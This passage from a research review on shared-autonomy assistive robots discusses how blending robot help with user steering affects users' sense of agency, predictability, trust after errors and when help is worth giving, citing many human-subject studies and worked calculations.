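θ = arctan(0.6 ÷ 0.4) ≈ 56°

The angle between the arm's movement and the user's command depends on both α and how far the robot's command is from the user's. If the robot's command were only 20 degrees away from the user's, the same α of 0.6 would turn the arm 12 degrees from where the user was steering. According to the comparator model, the user should then feel much more in control, although the robot's share of the command is the same.

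Collier and colleagues propose the disagreement angle as a measure of the immediate feeling of agency. Reaches with large angles tended to have agency ratings below the midpoint, which gives the measure some support. But the angle also tends to grow with the assistance level, α, so the angle and the ratings could be related only because both depend on α. They also could compare the angle only with ratings, which are judgements of agency rather than the immediate feeling.

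They also assume that users expect the arm to follow the joystick exactly, whatever the value of α. That is plausible for beginners, but someone who has used the robot for months may have learned how it helps and expect the blended motion, so a 56-degree difference might not feel like a mismatch.

Some evidence suggests that it is reasonable for the angle to ignore speed. In the cursor experiment reported in *The effects of prediction errors and movement speed on pseudo-haptic sensations*, 23 people felt much more agency when they had a larger share of control over the cursor. Speed made little difference, reducing agency only when participants had full control and the cursor moved at a quarter of its normal speed.

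### When help strengthens the sense of agency

In some experiments, people felt more in control with help than without it. *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* (Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada, 2021) describes a 2015 study by Wen, Yamashita and Asama in which people pressed keys to steer a dot into a square. In one condition, the computer prevented the dot from moving away from the square. Participants performed better and felt more in control, although the dot no longer followed all their commands. They hadn't noticed the help, but Inoue, Takeda and Kimura found the same effect in 2017 with people who knew about it.

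Ueda and colleagues then tested how much help people could receive before they felt less in control. In two experiments with 30 people each, participants used a joystick to keep a cursor on the centre of a moving bar. The computer reduced their error by a fixed percentage. If a participant was 60 pixels off centre, the screen showed the cursor 40 pixels off with 33% automation and 6 pixels off with 90%. Although they don't describe it this way, this is the same weighted average that many robotic arms use, applied to positions:

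displayed position = α × centre of the bar + (1 − α) × user's position

People felt significantly more in control with 33% automation than with none. At 66%, 80%, 85% and 90%, their ratings did not differ significantly from those without automation, and at 95% and 100% they were significantly lower. Ueda and colleagues conclude that a small contribution from the user may be enough to maintain their sense of agency, but the lack of a significant difference at 90% doesn't prove that agency was unaffected.

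Collier and colleagues' participants already felt less in control at an α of 0.5. People tolerated 0.9 here partly because the help was hard to notice. The researchers didn't mention it to participants, who never saw where the cursor would have been without it. A person who is tracking the bar fairly well is also close to its centre, so the computer doesn't have to move the cursor far. In the example above, 90% automation moves it 54 pixels on a screen 2,560 pixels wide. With a robotic arm, by contrast, an α of 0.9 could turn the gripper 84 degrees away from the user's direction if the robot's command were at right angles to the user's.

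At 90% automation, participants still felt in control although their own mistakes had only a tenth of their normal effect on what they saw. The feeling may not require influence over the task. *Task-irrelevant object response to action enhances the sense of agency* reports that people felt more agency over an automated object when it responded to their actions in a way unrelated to the task. A designer could therefore raise agency ratings without giving users more control over the task.

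### Automating the decision

In the cursor experiments, the computer improved a movement the person was making. *Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues, 2012) studied automation that takes over the steps before an action. Thirteen people supervised a simulated aircraft and had to change course when another aircraft got in the way. In the least automated condition, they chose a new heading, set it with a scroll wheel and pressed a button to carry it out. In the second condition, the computer chose the heading. In the third, the computer also set the heading, and in the fourth it did everything.

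After each manoeuvre, participants estimated the time between the button press and a message showing whether the manoeuvre had worked. In the fully automated condition, they estimated it from a light and a sound instead. After every nine manoeuvres, they rated how strongly they felt they had caused them. With each increase in automation, their time estimates became longer, which suggests weaker agency, and their ratings fell.

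Participants pressed the same button in three of the four conditions, so the differences between those three must come from what they did before pressing it. Choosing and preparing an action therefore seem to contribute to the sense of agency. This might also explain why Yang and colleagues' participants expected to lose less agency to a robot they had taught.

Each participant's time estimates tended to fall as their ratings rose across the four conditions (average correlation −0.84). But the level of automation affected both measures, so this correlation doesn't settle Bergström and colleagues' doubts about whether the two agree in general. Automation had no significant effect on time estimates at the shortest delay, 750 milliseconds. A robotic arm should respond to a joystick faster than that, so the timing results may not apply to it.

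Giving an instruction may produce only a limited feeling of agency over what follows. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (2026) reports an experiment in which people pressed a key that caused a beep, and the computer made a movement later. Their time estimates suggested that they felt agency over the beep but not over the movement. Similarly, someone who taps a picture of a cup to have a robot pick it up may feel that they did the tapping, but not that they picked up the cup. They could still judge, correctly, that they got themselves a drink.

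### Helping only where accuracy matters

If unexpected corrections weaken the sense of agency, a robot could preserve it by correcting only the parts of a movement that need to be accurate. Kille, Panchea and colleagues (2026) tried this with a powered wheelchair in *Locomotion Variability and User Experience in Smart Wheelchair Human–Robot Interaction*. Participants walked behind the wheelchair and repeatedly pushed it from a doorway to a marked position just beyond another opening, while sensors in the handles converted the force into movement.

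Each person first made 15 trips without help, and the researchers calculated that person's average path. The wheelchair then helped by turning toward that path, without changing the forward speed. In one version, it helped throughout the trip. In the other, it helped fully at the start and the end, but its help faded to nothing at the halfway point, where the exact route didn't matter.

The table shows average ratings from the 18 participants with usable data. The scales run from 1 to 7 for agency and usefulness, and from −3 to +3 for user experience.

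| Rating | No help | Help throughout | Help mainly near the start and end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sense of agency | 5.69 | 4.81 | 5.48 |
| Perceived usefulness | 4.67 | 5.08 | 5.33 |
| User experience | 0.41 | 1.17 | 1.10 |

Continuous help significantly reduced the sense of agency compared with no help (p = 0.002) and with selective help (p = 0.013). Agency did not differ significantly between selective help and no help. Some participants said the wheelchair felt as if it were on rails under continuous help, although it was guiding them along their own usual path. The effect on participants' actual movement was fairly small. The typical spread of their paths at the widest point was about 20 cm under continuous help, compared with 23 cm under selective help.

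The location of the help may not have been what mattered, because selective help was also less help overall, and Kille and colleagues did not test weaker help spread evenly over the whole path. Neither kind of help made people significantly more accurate at the end of the trip, so participants had no obvious improvement to take credit for. They also pushed the wheelchair instead of riding in it, so wheelchair users might not feel the same way.

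As in Javdani's feeding study, people liked help even when it reduced their sense of agency. Both kinds of help scored significantly higher for user experience than no help, and their scores did not differ significantly from each other. The advantage over no help may be exaggerated, since everyone did the trips without help first and may have found the assisted trips more novel. But the order of the two assisted versions varied, so order is less likely to explain why they scored about the same despite the difference in agency.

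### Why the results differ

The sense of agency seems to depend less on how much a machine does than on how noticeably the result differs from what the user intended. Collier and colleagues' participants could see the arm moving in a different direction from the joystick. Continuous wheelchair assistance kept correcting people who were already steering well enough. In the cursor experiments, by contrast, assistance moved the cursor or dot toward where people wanted it to go, and they could see that they were doing better.

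Timing matters in a similar way. In *Agency-preserving robotic assistance for grasp slip recovery in body-powered prostheses* (Davis, Abbott and Stuart, 2025), 20 people with typical arm function used a shoulder harness to control a virtual gripper and stop an object from slipping. The gripper also tightened by itself, between 0 and 600 milliseconds after the slip began. People felt more agency when this help came close to when they would have reacted, and they still performed better than without it. They knew about the help and could feel it through the harness, so help doesn't have to be hidden to preserve some of the sense of agency.

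More control over the steps of a task can reduce users' sense of agency if the controls are unreliable. In *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* (Douglas, Di Vincenzo and colleagues, 2026), 30 healthy adults controlled simulated kitchen robots with eye movements and brain signals recorded from the scalp. They rated their agency significantly lower in the mode that gave them the most control than in the two more automated modes. In that mode, they steered the robot around the kitchen with their eyes, and whenever it failed to grasp an object, they had to select the object and give the command again. Brain signals recorded from the scalp are noisy and easy to misread, so the robot might often have failed to do what they intended.

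Ueda and colleagues offer an explanation that could cover both groups of results. People may combine the comparison between predicted and actual movement with other evidence, such as how well the task is going, and give more weight to whichever is more reliable. Someone who steers a visible arm with a good joystick can predict its movement accurately, so any deviation stands out. When the interface is noisy or the cursor is hidden, users can't predict the movement as well and have to judge more by the outcome, so help that improves the outcome could strengthen their sense of agency.

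None of these experiments varied both the quality of the controls and the amount of help, so this explanation remains a hypothesis. If it is right, a person who controls a robotic arm with a breath switch should lose less sense of agency when the robot helps than a skilled joystick user does, and might gain some. None of the studies specifically recruited people who need an assistive robot, and Collier and colleagues warn that disabled people may experience agency differently. But the hypothesis would fit the popcorn study, in which most participants had fairly good use of their arms and preferred the joystick.

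## Predictable and explained assistance

If unexpected movements weaken the sense of agency, a robot might be able to help a great deal without weakening it, as long as its movements are predictable, meaning that the user can foresee them. In a navigation experiment reported in *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025), participants felt that the robot "seemed to have a mind of its own".

### Predictability, correctness and control

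A robot can correctly infer what its user wants and still move in a way the user doesn't expect. *Visualization of Intended Assistance for Acceptance of Shared Control* (Brooks and Szafir, 2020) gives the example of an arm that has identified the right object but has to move away from it first because one of its joints has reached its limit. The user may conclude that the robot has guessed wrong. *An Intent-based Task-aware Shared Control Framework for Intuitive Hands Free Telemanipulation* (Bowman, Zhang and Zhang, 2020) describes a similar problem with grasping. Many systems take over near the end of a reach and use a pre-defined grasp, which can look so different from the user's own movement that the user feels they have lost control.

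A robot can also be predictable without being controllable. Users of the feeding robot that delivered a bite every 45 seconds could predict the next bite but couldn't delay it. Explaining what a robot will do therefore doesn't give users more control, although it may help them use the control they have.

Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, distinguish predictable motion from legible motion. Predictable motion is what someone who knows the goal would expect, usually a direct path. Legible motion lets someone who doesn't know the goal work it out quickly. When two cups stand side by side, a straight reach toward one of them is predictable but not legible, because a reach toward the other would look almost the same. A reach that swings out wide makes the target clear, but people don't expect it.

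Someone who shares the steering with a robot knows their own goal but not whether the robot has guessed it. They need to know what the robot has guessed so they can decide whether to correct it, and which path it will take so its movements don't surprise them.

### How countersteering misleads the robot

Surprising the user can also make the robot's guesses worse, because it infers the goal from the user's steering. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, list this closed loop between prediction and user behaviour among the challenges for shared autonomy. Suppose a user wants a cup straight ahead, and a glass stands to the left of it:

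1. The robot gives the cup a probability of 70% and the glass 30%.
2. It helps toward the cup, but first swings the gripper to the right to reach the handle.
3. The user didn't foresee this and thinks the robot is heading for something else, so they push the joystick hard to the left.
4. The robot's software assumes that people steer toward what they want. Say it treats a hard push to the left as four times as likely from someone who wants the glass as from someone who wants the cup.
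5. It multiplies each probability by that likelihood, which gives 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for the cup and 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 for the glass. The glass now has a probability of 1.2 ÷ 1.9, or 63%.
6. The robot starts helping toward the glass, and the user has to correct a mistake that didn't exist until they countersteered.

The loop may end there, since steering back to the right would favour the cup again, but the user has done extra work because of a correct initial guess.

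Some systems update their estimate of the user's goal only from the user's input, so that the robot doesn't learn from its own movements. Mullen, Mosier and colleagues (2021) did this in *Communicating Inferred Goals with Passive Augmented Reality and Active Haptic Feedback*. The robot's movements still affect the estimate, however, because the user reacts to them.

Another approach is to change how the robot interprets steering. In *Learning User Models During Shared Autonomy* (2016), Javdani, Bagnell and Srinivasa pointed out that researchers generally model people's steering using data from direct teleoperation, although people steer differently when a robot is helping and sometimes fight it. They proposed starting with that model, adjusting it with data from assisted steering, and repeating the process because each change in the assistance can change how people steer. They had not yet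 tested the method, but were preparing an online grid experiment like the one Javdani's thesis later reported.

### Displaying the goal and the path

Designers can also try to prevent the surprise by showing users what the robot has inferred. Brooks and Szafir tested this with 27 people, who wore augmented-reality headsets while steering a robot to grasp four objects on a table. One group saw no display of the robot's plans. A second group saw a sphere around an object whenever the robot estimated a probability above 50% that it was the user's target. A third group also saw virtual images of the gripper along the robot's planned path. Everyone began with direct teleoperation and then used assistance levels (α) of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.99 in random order.

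The table gives averages over the three assistance levels. Hands-off time is the share of each successful grasp during which the participant did not steer.

| Display | Hands-off time | Predictability (1 to 5) | Usability (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 2.2 | 63 |
| Goal | 39% | 2.3 | 65 |
| Goal and path | 58% | 3.2 | 77 |

Showing the goal and the path significantly increased hands-off time (p = 0.010) and predictability (p = 0.031), but showing only the goal did not significantly change either. Usability did not differ significantly, although the study could have missed a real improvement because the groups were small. Participants rated predictability themselves, and Brooks and Szafir did not test whether they could say where the arm would go next.

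In a later study, *Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy* (Hoegerman, Sagheb and colleagues, 2024), ten people guided a robotic arm to a green cube. They gave significantly less input when a screen showed the probability that the robot assigned to each object being the goal, and they strongly preferred having the screen.

The results may differ because the robots took different kinds of paths. The arm in the 2024 study moved roughly straight toward the likely goals, so anyone who knew the goal could guess the path. Brooks and Szafir's robot followed two- or three-stage grasps that an expert had demonstrated, which may have been harder to predict.

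Hoegerman and colleagues also realised that if a display changes how people steer, the robot should interpret their steering differently. Many systems assume that users trade progress toward their goal against effort:

cost to the user = change in distance to the goal + size of the input

When the robot displays its estimate, users can let go if it is right, so input makes sense mainly when it is wrong. The researchers therefore multiplied the effort by the probability that the robot displayed for that goal:

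cost to the user = change in distance to the goal + displayed probability × size of the input

Suppose the display shows an 80% chance that the user wants a fork and a 20% chance that they want a spoon, and the user makes a push of size 1 that brings the gripper 1 cm closer to both. The first formula gives the push the same cost for either goal (−1 + 1 = 0), so the robot's estimate doesn't change. The second gives it a cost of −0.2 if the user wants the fork and −0.8 if they want the spoon. A lower cost makes a goal more likely, so with the formula's sensitivity set to 1, the probability of the fork falls from 80% to 69%, because the robot treats continued steering as a sign that its displayed guess may be wrong.

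Twelve people then did three kitchen tasks using this method, the older method, and the older method with a display. They gave significantly less input with the new method in every task and rated the robot as easier to control. Ten of the twelve had used robots before.

Belsare and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that displays affect the robot's guesses. They had 25 people put groceries on shelves and sort recycling using direct teleoperation, shared autonomy without a display, and shared autonomy with four different displays. In two of the displays, a tablet either drew a box around the inferred object or put boxes and confidence scores on all the candidates. In the other two, a voice in the participant's headphones either named the inferred object whenever it changed or read out the likely candidates with their probabilities.

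With any of the four displays, the robot's inferred goal matched the participant's task significantly more of the time and changed significantly less often. The software that inferred the goal and blended the commands was the same in every assisted condition, so the improvement must have come from how people steered. They may have countersteered less than they did without the displays, or they may have stopped steering once they saw that the robot had the right object.

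### Showing the goal through motion

A robot can also reveal its guess about the user's goal by how it moves, so the user doesn't have to look at a screen. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, programmed a robot to choose movements that both approach the inferred goal and distinguish it from the nearest alternative. For example, two boxes might be 50 cm ahead of the gripper and 8 cm apart. If the gripper heads straight for the right-hand box, each centimetre of travel brings it 1 cm closer to that box and 0.99 cm closer to the other. If it veers 30 degrees to the right instead, it gets 0.90 cm closer to the right-hand box and 0.82 cm closer to the other. It approaches the right-hand box a tenth more slowly, but the difference in its progress towards the two boxes is about six times as large.

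In a simulation with 20 people, Liu and colleagues paused each trial halfway and asked which of two objects the robot had inferred. Participants were right 54% of the time with ordinary assistance, little better than guessing. They were right 96% of the time with moderately legible motion and 99% with highly legible motion. Some found the highly legible version too assertive.

Fifteen people then used a real arm to reach one of two boxes. With legible motion, they gave 27% less joystick input (p = 0.004) and rated the robot as much more intuitive, but the average reach took 12% longer (11.1 seconds instead of 9.9). The targets were close together, where ordinary assistance is most ambiguous, so the benefit may be smaller when they are farther apart. The researchers did not test cases where the robot confidently guessed the wrong target, and legible motion might make those errors harder for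 users to override.

The drop in joystick input suggests that people mostly didn't steer against legible motion, even though it is a deliberate detour. An earlier study, *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, 2015), also found that legible motion led to more fluent teamwork than predictable motion. But Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) reported that motion which strays too far from what people expect confuses them and makes them less sure of the robot's goal, so they limited how unpredictable the robot could become.

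In *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) conveyed the robot's guess about the user's goal through how readily the arm responded. When the robot was unsure, the arm moved more sluggishly if the user steered away from its best guess. At half the confidence needed for stronger guidance, damping was three times as high when the user steered directly away from the guess as when they steered toward it. When the robot was confident, it actively guided the arm.

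Twelve people, nine of them with a background in robotics, tested this method against direct teleoperation and ordinary shared autonomy by using each to grasp stationery. They finished faster with the new method, and ten preferred it. It also brought their commands closer to the robot's, which ordinary shared autonomy did not do. When participants had to go back and forth between objects, their commands conflicted with the robot's more under ordinary shared autonomy than under direct teleoperation. We would expect this from a countersteering loop, but the robot may also have been slow to detect that the goal had changed.

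The new method gave people more information, but it also helped them more by guiding the arm toward the goal and away from awkward positions. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from users understanding the robot better.

### Attention, trust and felt control

Displays distract users from the task or anything else they want to do. Mullen and colleagues measured this by having ten people play a computer game while helping a robot work out where to put things. The robot showed its guesses on the game screen or in an augmented-reality headset, signalled that it needed guidance through a wristband that squeezed and vibrated, or used the headset and wristband together.

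People scored significantly higher in the game when they wore the wristband, presumably because they could ignore the robot until it alerted them. The headset alone did not significantly reduce the time they spent steering, but the headset and wristband together did. Several participants found the headset uncomfortable. Every condition included some kind of feedback, so the study can't show how much attention a display takes compared with having no display.

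Participants in the study by Belsare and colleagues did not always prefer more information. For shelving, 52% preferred the display with all the candidates and their confidence scores. For sorting, where the table was more cluttered, only 16% preferred it, and 48% preferred the single box. Hardly anyone chose the voice that read out probabilities, which one participant called "so distracting that I couldn't concentrate on the task at all". Only one of the 25 participants preferred direct teleoperation for shelving, and two preferred it for sorting.

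Trust improved less consistently than coordination. Across four displays and two tasks, only the single box in the sorting task significantly raised trust compared with unexplained assistance, from 4.6 to 5.5 out of 7. There is even less evidence about how much control users felt they had. Hoegerman and colleagues asked how easy the robot was to control, but none of these studies measured the sense of agency the way Collier and colleagues did.

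None of these studies reports recruiting people who need an assistive arm. People who steer with head movements might find it hard to glance at a tablet without moving the robot, so they may benefit more from legible motion or a wristband.

### Explaining assistance or reducing it

None of these studies compares explaining the assistance with giving less of it. Brooks and Szafir varied both the display and the assistance level, but report the effect of each display averaged over all three levels, so we can't tell whether people found strong assistance with a visible path more predictable than weak assistance without one.

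Collier and colleagues' participants lost most of their sense of agency between α = 0.25 and α = 0.75, so researchers could test both levels of assistance with and without a display of the path. If people felt as much agency at 0.75 with the display as at 0.25 without it, explaining the stronger assistance would be better than weakening it, because weak assistance saves little work. Brooks and Szafir's participants averaged 89 control actions per grasp under direct teleoperation, 85 at α = 0.25, 65 at α = 0.5 and 44 at α = 0.99.

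## What wrong guesses about intent cost

A display can help users notice a wrong guess sooner, but they still have to stop the robot and steer it back. How sure a robot should be before it helps depends on how much trouble a wrong guess causes the user compared with how much correct help saves.

### Wrong goals and failed grasps

Suppose a user wants the blue cup. The robot may head for the red cup, which is a wrong goal, or reach for the blue cup and drop it, which is bad execution. These errors feel different to a user who is steering. A robot with the wrong goal pulls against the joystick and overrides the user's choice of cup, whereas a robot that drops the blue cup was at least following that choice. But the user can often correct a wrong goal on the way, while a drop comes with little warning and may spill the drink.

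People who only watch a robot may judge bad execution more harshly. Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed 326 people online videos of a robotic arm that was supposed to put a plastic bottle in a bin (*Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*). Before and after the video, participants bet $2 on either the robot's next attempt or a coin toss, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. This gave a score from −5 (very confident in the coin) to +5 (very confident in the robot).

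The average score fell by 3.40 points when the robot pushed the bottle instead of gripping it, and by 2.46 when it froze. It fell by only 1.68 when the robot put a marker in a mug and by 0.67 when it put a stapler in the bin. When the robot threw away a reusable thermos, the score rose by 0.19. Participants seem to have given the robot some credit for handling objects well, even the wrong ones. One participant who saw the stapler video thought the robot was capable but wasn't sure it would pick the right item next time.

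The evidence for a difference between these failures is weak. The p-value was 0.034, but it rose to 0.068 after Violette and colleagues corrected for running several tests. Also, 42% of the people who watched the robot throw away the thermos thought it had succeeded rather than made an error.

In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026), 54 people assembled tangram puzzles with a robot that made deliberate mistakes. Thirty-six of them saw the robot put a piece in the wrong place, fail to grip a piece, and freeze for 15 seconds. They judged the misplaced piece and the failed grip about equally severe (p = 0.66), and both significantly worse than the freeze.

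Some participants considered the misplaced piece a minor problem because they could easily move it. Others worried that it would cause problems later, or doubted themselves. "It made me believe I was analysing the puzzle wrong," one said. A wheelchair user who can't reach the table would find such a mistake much harder to fix. Nobody was steering the robot in either study, so the results don't show how people feel when a robot resists their steering because it has the wrong goal.

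### When help is worth giving

Suppose that correct help saves the user S seconds, wrong help costs L seconds, and the robot has a probability p of being right. On average, helping saves

expected saving = p × S − (1 − p) × L

Helping is worthwhile when this is greater than zero, which means that

p > L ÷ (S + L)

If correct help saves 4 seconds and wrong help wastes 12, the robot should help only when it is more than 75% sure of what the user wants, because 12 ÷ (4 + 12) = 0.75. Helping when 80% sure saves an average of 0.8 seconds (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 12), while helping when 70% sure wastes an average of 0.8 seconds.

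If frustration makes the loss feel twice as large, L becomes 24 and the threshold rises to 24 ÷ 28, or about 0.86. Help from a robot that is 80% sure still saves time on average, but it feels to the user like an average loss of 1.6 seconds. An engineer who only timed the trials would conclude that the help worked, even though the user would want to turn it off.

The formula also leaves out several things that matter to users:

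- **The value of steering.** If giving up control feels as bad as losing c seconds, even when the robot is right, the threshold becomes (L + c) ÷ (S + L). With c = 1, it rises from 0.75 to about 0.81. If c is as large as S, even a robot that is always right isn't worth having.
- **Lost trust.** Suppose a wrong guess makes the user switch off the help for the next five reaches, when it would have saved an average of 2 seconds each. The guess then costs 22 seconds instead of 12, and the threshold is about 0.85.
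- **Timing.** A robot that waits will know more about the goal, but it will have less of the movement left to help with. If S falls to 2 seconds and L stays at 12, the threshold rises to 0.86.
- **Risk.** Seconds are a poor measure of what it costs to knock over a hot drink.

The threshold applies when the robot commits to one goal and gives full help. A wrong guess does less harm under Javdani's method, in which the robot helps with all the likely goals at once, or under blending that gives the robot more control as its confidence rises.

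### Strong and weak help when the robot is wrong

Dragan and Srinivasa's experiment with eight students shows how much users can lose when a robot gives the wrong help. It compared a "timid" mode with an "aggressive" one, in which the robot could take over completely. When the robot guessed the target correctly, it moved toward it from the start. Otherwise, it moved toward whichever of the two objects was closer to the user's current position, which at first was the wrong one.

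| Task | Robot's guess | Faster mode | Preferred mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Right | About the same | Divided |
| Hard | Right | Aggressive, for all 8 students | Aggressive, all 8 students |
| Easy | Wrong | Timid | Timid |
| Hard | Wrong | Timid | Timid |

In Dragan and Srinivasa's study, tasks took about 28 seconds on average. They took 30.1 seconds longer when the robot was wrong than when it was right, and 22.9 seconds longer when they were hard than when they were easy. Over all the tasks, the aggressive mode was 19.4 seconds slower than the timid mode. All three differences were significant.

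These averages give a rough estimate of how often the robot must guess right for the aggressive mode to be faster overall than the timid one. The robot was wrong in half the tasks, so the aggressive mode must have lost about 39 seconds more when it was wrong than it saved when it was right (2 × 19.4). Tasks with a right guess took only about 13 seconds on average, so the aggressive mode can't have saved more than about 26 seconds on those. Even with that saving, the robot would have to be right at least 71% of the time. With a more plausible saving of 10 seconds, it would have to be right 83% of the time.

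Preferences mostly followed these times, but when the robot was wrong on a hard task, some students strongly preferred the timid mode even though it saved them less time than it saved others. We would expect this if wrong guesses frustrated students as well as slowing them down, but the experiment didn't measure frustration.

Wrong guesses probably do less harm than the experiment suggests. The robot's confidence depended only on its distance from the object it was heading for, so its confidence in the wrong object could be high even while the user was steering away from that object. A system that infers the goal from steering should detect the mistake sooner.

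People can also learn to work around bad help. In Aronson and Short (2024), members of the public used a robot to pick up a cup while its assistance pushed toward wrong goals. They still succeeded, but they had to change how they steered.

In their 2013 journal article, Dragan and Srinivasa add that the amount of help should depend on the robot's confidence in the user and on who the user is, as well as its confidence in its guess. If a user steers badly, correct help saves more time, so the robot can reasonably help when it is less confident.

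### How errors change trust

After the robot guessed wrong, some students in Dragan and Srinivasa's study no longer trusted the aggressive mode. They also couldn't tell from the robot's motion whether it was right. A wrong guess can therefore make people resist correct help later. The time recorded for the trial with the error doesn't reflect this resistance.

Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012), in *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, tested whether the timing of errors matters. Participants operated a robot whose automatic mode became unreliable at different points. This affected how much they trusted the robot, and when and how often they switched modes. According to *The role of successful human-robot interaction on trust* (2021), which reviews this research, Desai and colleagues found that trust fell more the earlier the robot became unreliable.

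Many studies could miss this effect because they ask about trust only at the end. In *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust*, Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013) measured trust while people were using a robot, and found that the trust people lost to early errors didn't show up in questionnaires afterwards. They also found that trust lagged behind changes in the robot's performance. When the robot showed how confident it was, people changed how they divided control with it, regardless of how much they trusted it.

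Tabatabaei and colleagues also found a large initial drop in trust, from an average of 6.66 out of 7 after a first puzzle without errors to 5.69 after the first failure. Trust didn't change significantly between the second and third failures. This fits the idea that the first error reduces trust the most, but every participant's first failure came at the same point, so the study didn't test whether an earlier one would have reduced it more.

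The studies disagree about how well trust recovers. In the betting study, Violette and colleagues followed each failure with videos of two successes. After those videos, 95% of all participants bet on the robot with a confidence of at least 3 out of 5. People who had seen only a failure in their first video still scored lower than those whose first video included a success (3.88 compared with 4.58, p < 0.001). But they had also seen one fewer success, so the gap may not be a lasting effect of the failure.

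Betting on the robot also makes sense if it is more than 50% likely to succeed, whereas in the earlier example help is worthwhile only above 75%. Someone might therefore be willing to bet on a robot again long before they would let it take over the steering.

In *Do Mistakes Matter?*, Wald, Puthuveetil and Erickson (2024) had one robot wipe shaving cream off the legs of ten younger adults (median age 26) and another feed them with a spoon. Each robot did its task three times without errors and then six more times with three deliberate errors, which included pressing down on the leg and dropping food on the participant.

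Ratings of the bathing robot's reliability, competence and understandability fell when the errors began but had almost fully recovered by the end, even though the errors continued. The feeding robot's ratings fell and stayed low. Wald and colleagues suggest that participants may have found the bathing errors less severe.

Nine older adults (median age 83) tried only the feeding robot, and their trust didn't change significantly. This doesn't show that older people are more forgiving, because only four of the nine mentioned seeing an error, compared with eight of nine younger adults, and the change in trust didn't differ significantly between the age groups. All the errors involved bad execution rather than wrong goals.

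An apology seems to restore some of the trust people lose in a robot when it fails. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), 30 people rated their trust in a robot that delivered construction materials. The average rating was 65.3 out of 100 at the start, 76.5 after a successful delivery and 57.0 after a failure. It rose to 65.6 after the robot showed a sad face and apologised, which recovered 44% of the trust lost after the failure. In a second task, the apology recovered 38%.

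Admitting an error may be enough to raise users' trust, even if the robot can't say what went wrong. After a misplaced piece or a failed grip, Tabatabaei's participants trusted the robot significantly more if it said that something might have gone wrong and asked them to fix it than if it said nothing. Their trust was not significantly higher when it explained and corrected the error. Some participants liked being asked to help, but others thought the robot should have fixed its own mistake.

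These results suggest that a few errors don't necessarily ruin trust, but most of the participants could stop using the robot afterwards. Bhattacharjee's participants said they would accept a feeding robot that failed fairly often. People who need a robot to eat may keep using it even after they stop trusting it, in which case continued use would be a poor measure of how much its errors bother them.

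### Measuring frustration while the robot helps

Most researchers ask users about frustration only after a task. In *Affective Shared Autonomy*, Liang, Tian and colleagues (2026) tried to detect it as it happened, so that a robot could help a struggling user. Their software estimated the user's emotional state from heart signals, arm movements and video of the face. If the estimated probability of frustration, stress, fatigue or sadness stayed above a threshold for one second, the robot took over one of its two arms and moved it toward an object.

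Thirty people used the two-armed robot to pick up blocks and test tubes. Ten had no help, ten had help based on the geometry of the task, and ten had help based on their estimated emotions. After each task, participants watched a recording and labelled how they had felt at selected moments. "Productive" in the table means focused or happy, and "adverse" means frustrated, stressed, tired or sad.

| Type of help | Productive | Adverse | Feeling of overall control (0 to 10) |
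|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7% | 13.4% | 5.8 |
| Based on geometry | 71.4% | 9.0% | 6.5 |
| Based on emotions | 79.2% | 11.0% | 7.4 |

The groups with help reported more productive states and fewer adverse ones, and felt more in control, although the robot sometimes took over an arm completely. But Liang and colleagues report no significance tests, and with ten people per group, differences of this size in the control ratings could easily be due to chance. Each person also tried only one type of help.

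It isn't clear that detecting emotions made the difference. The software identified the participant's state correctly only 26% of the time. Participants were focused for most of the task, so a program that always guessed "focused" would probably have been right more often. Participants who got help based on their emotions also reported slightly more adverse states and slightly lower overall satisfaction than those who got help based on geometry.

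The help itself caused some of the frustration. On the first and easiest task, people with geometry-based help reported the most negative feelings, and those without help reported the least. Participants watched the task so closely that they missed the pop-up messages announcing the help, and some then steered against the help. So a robot that responds to frustration by taking over might make it worse, especially if the user is frustrated because the robot has the wrong goal.

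It might be better to use the same signals to withdraw help when frustration rises just after the robot starts to move. Liang and colleagues didn't test this, and their robot kept helping even if the signs of frustration faded. They also didn't measure how much worse a wasted second feels when a robot causes it, so the doubling in the earlier calculation remains an assumption.

### Withdrawing help when no known goal fits

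The threshold works only if the robot's probabilities are right, and they can be badly wrong when users want something the robot doesn't know about. Suppose its list of goals contains a cup and a plate, and the user is steering toward a spoon. The robot calculates that someone who wanted the cup would steer this way only once in 1,000 times, and someone who wanted the plate only once in 20,000. Neither explanation is any good. But the robot assumes that one of them must be true, so the probability of the cup is

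0.001 ÷ (0.001 + 0.00005) ≈ 95%

This is well above the 75% threshold, and the robot confidently helps with the wrong goal.

Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, addressed this by asking how well the best goal explains the steering, instead of only whether it explains it better than the other goals. For each goal, the robot works out how much of a detour the user's path would be, as in the earlier example with two cups, and turns this detour cost into a confidence score:

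confidence = (time steps × dimensions of movement) ÷ (2 × (detour cost + λ))

The constant λ prevents the score from becoming extremely high when the detour is close to zero. Counting the time steps allows for the fact that people make more small steering errors on a longer path. The robot's share of the command is then

α = 1 − 1 ÷ confidence, or 0 if the confidence is below 1

For example, over 20 time steps of movement in three dimensions with λ = 1, a detour cost of 4 for the best goal gives a confidence of 60 ÷ 10 = 6, and the robot contributes 83% of the command. If the detour cost is 39, the confidence is 60 ÷ 80 = 0.75, and the user has full control. The user can then demonstrate the new task a few times so the robot can help with it in future.

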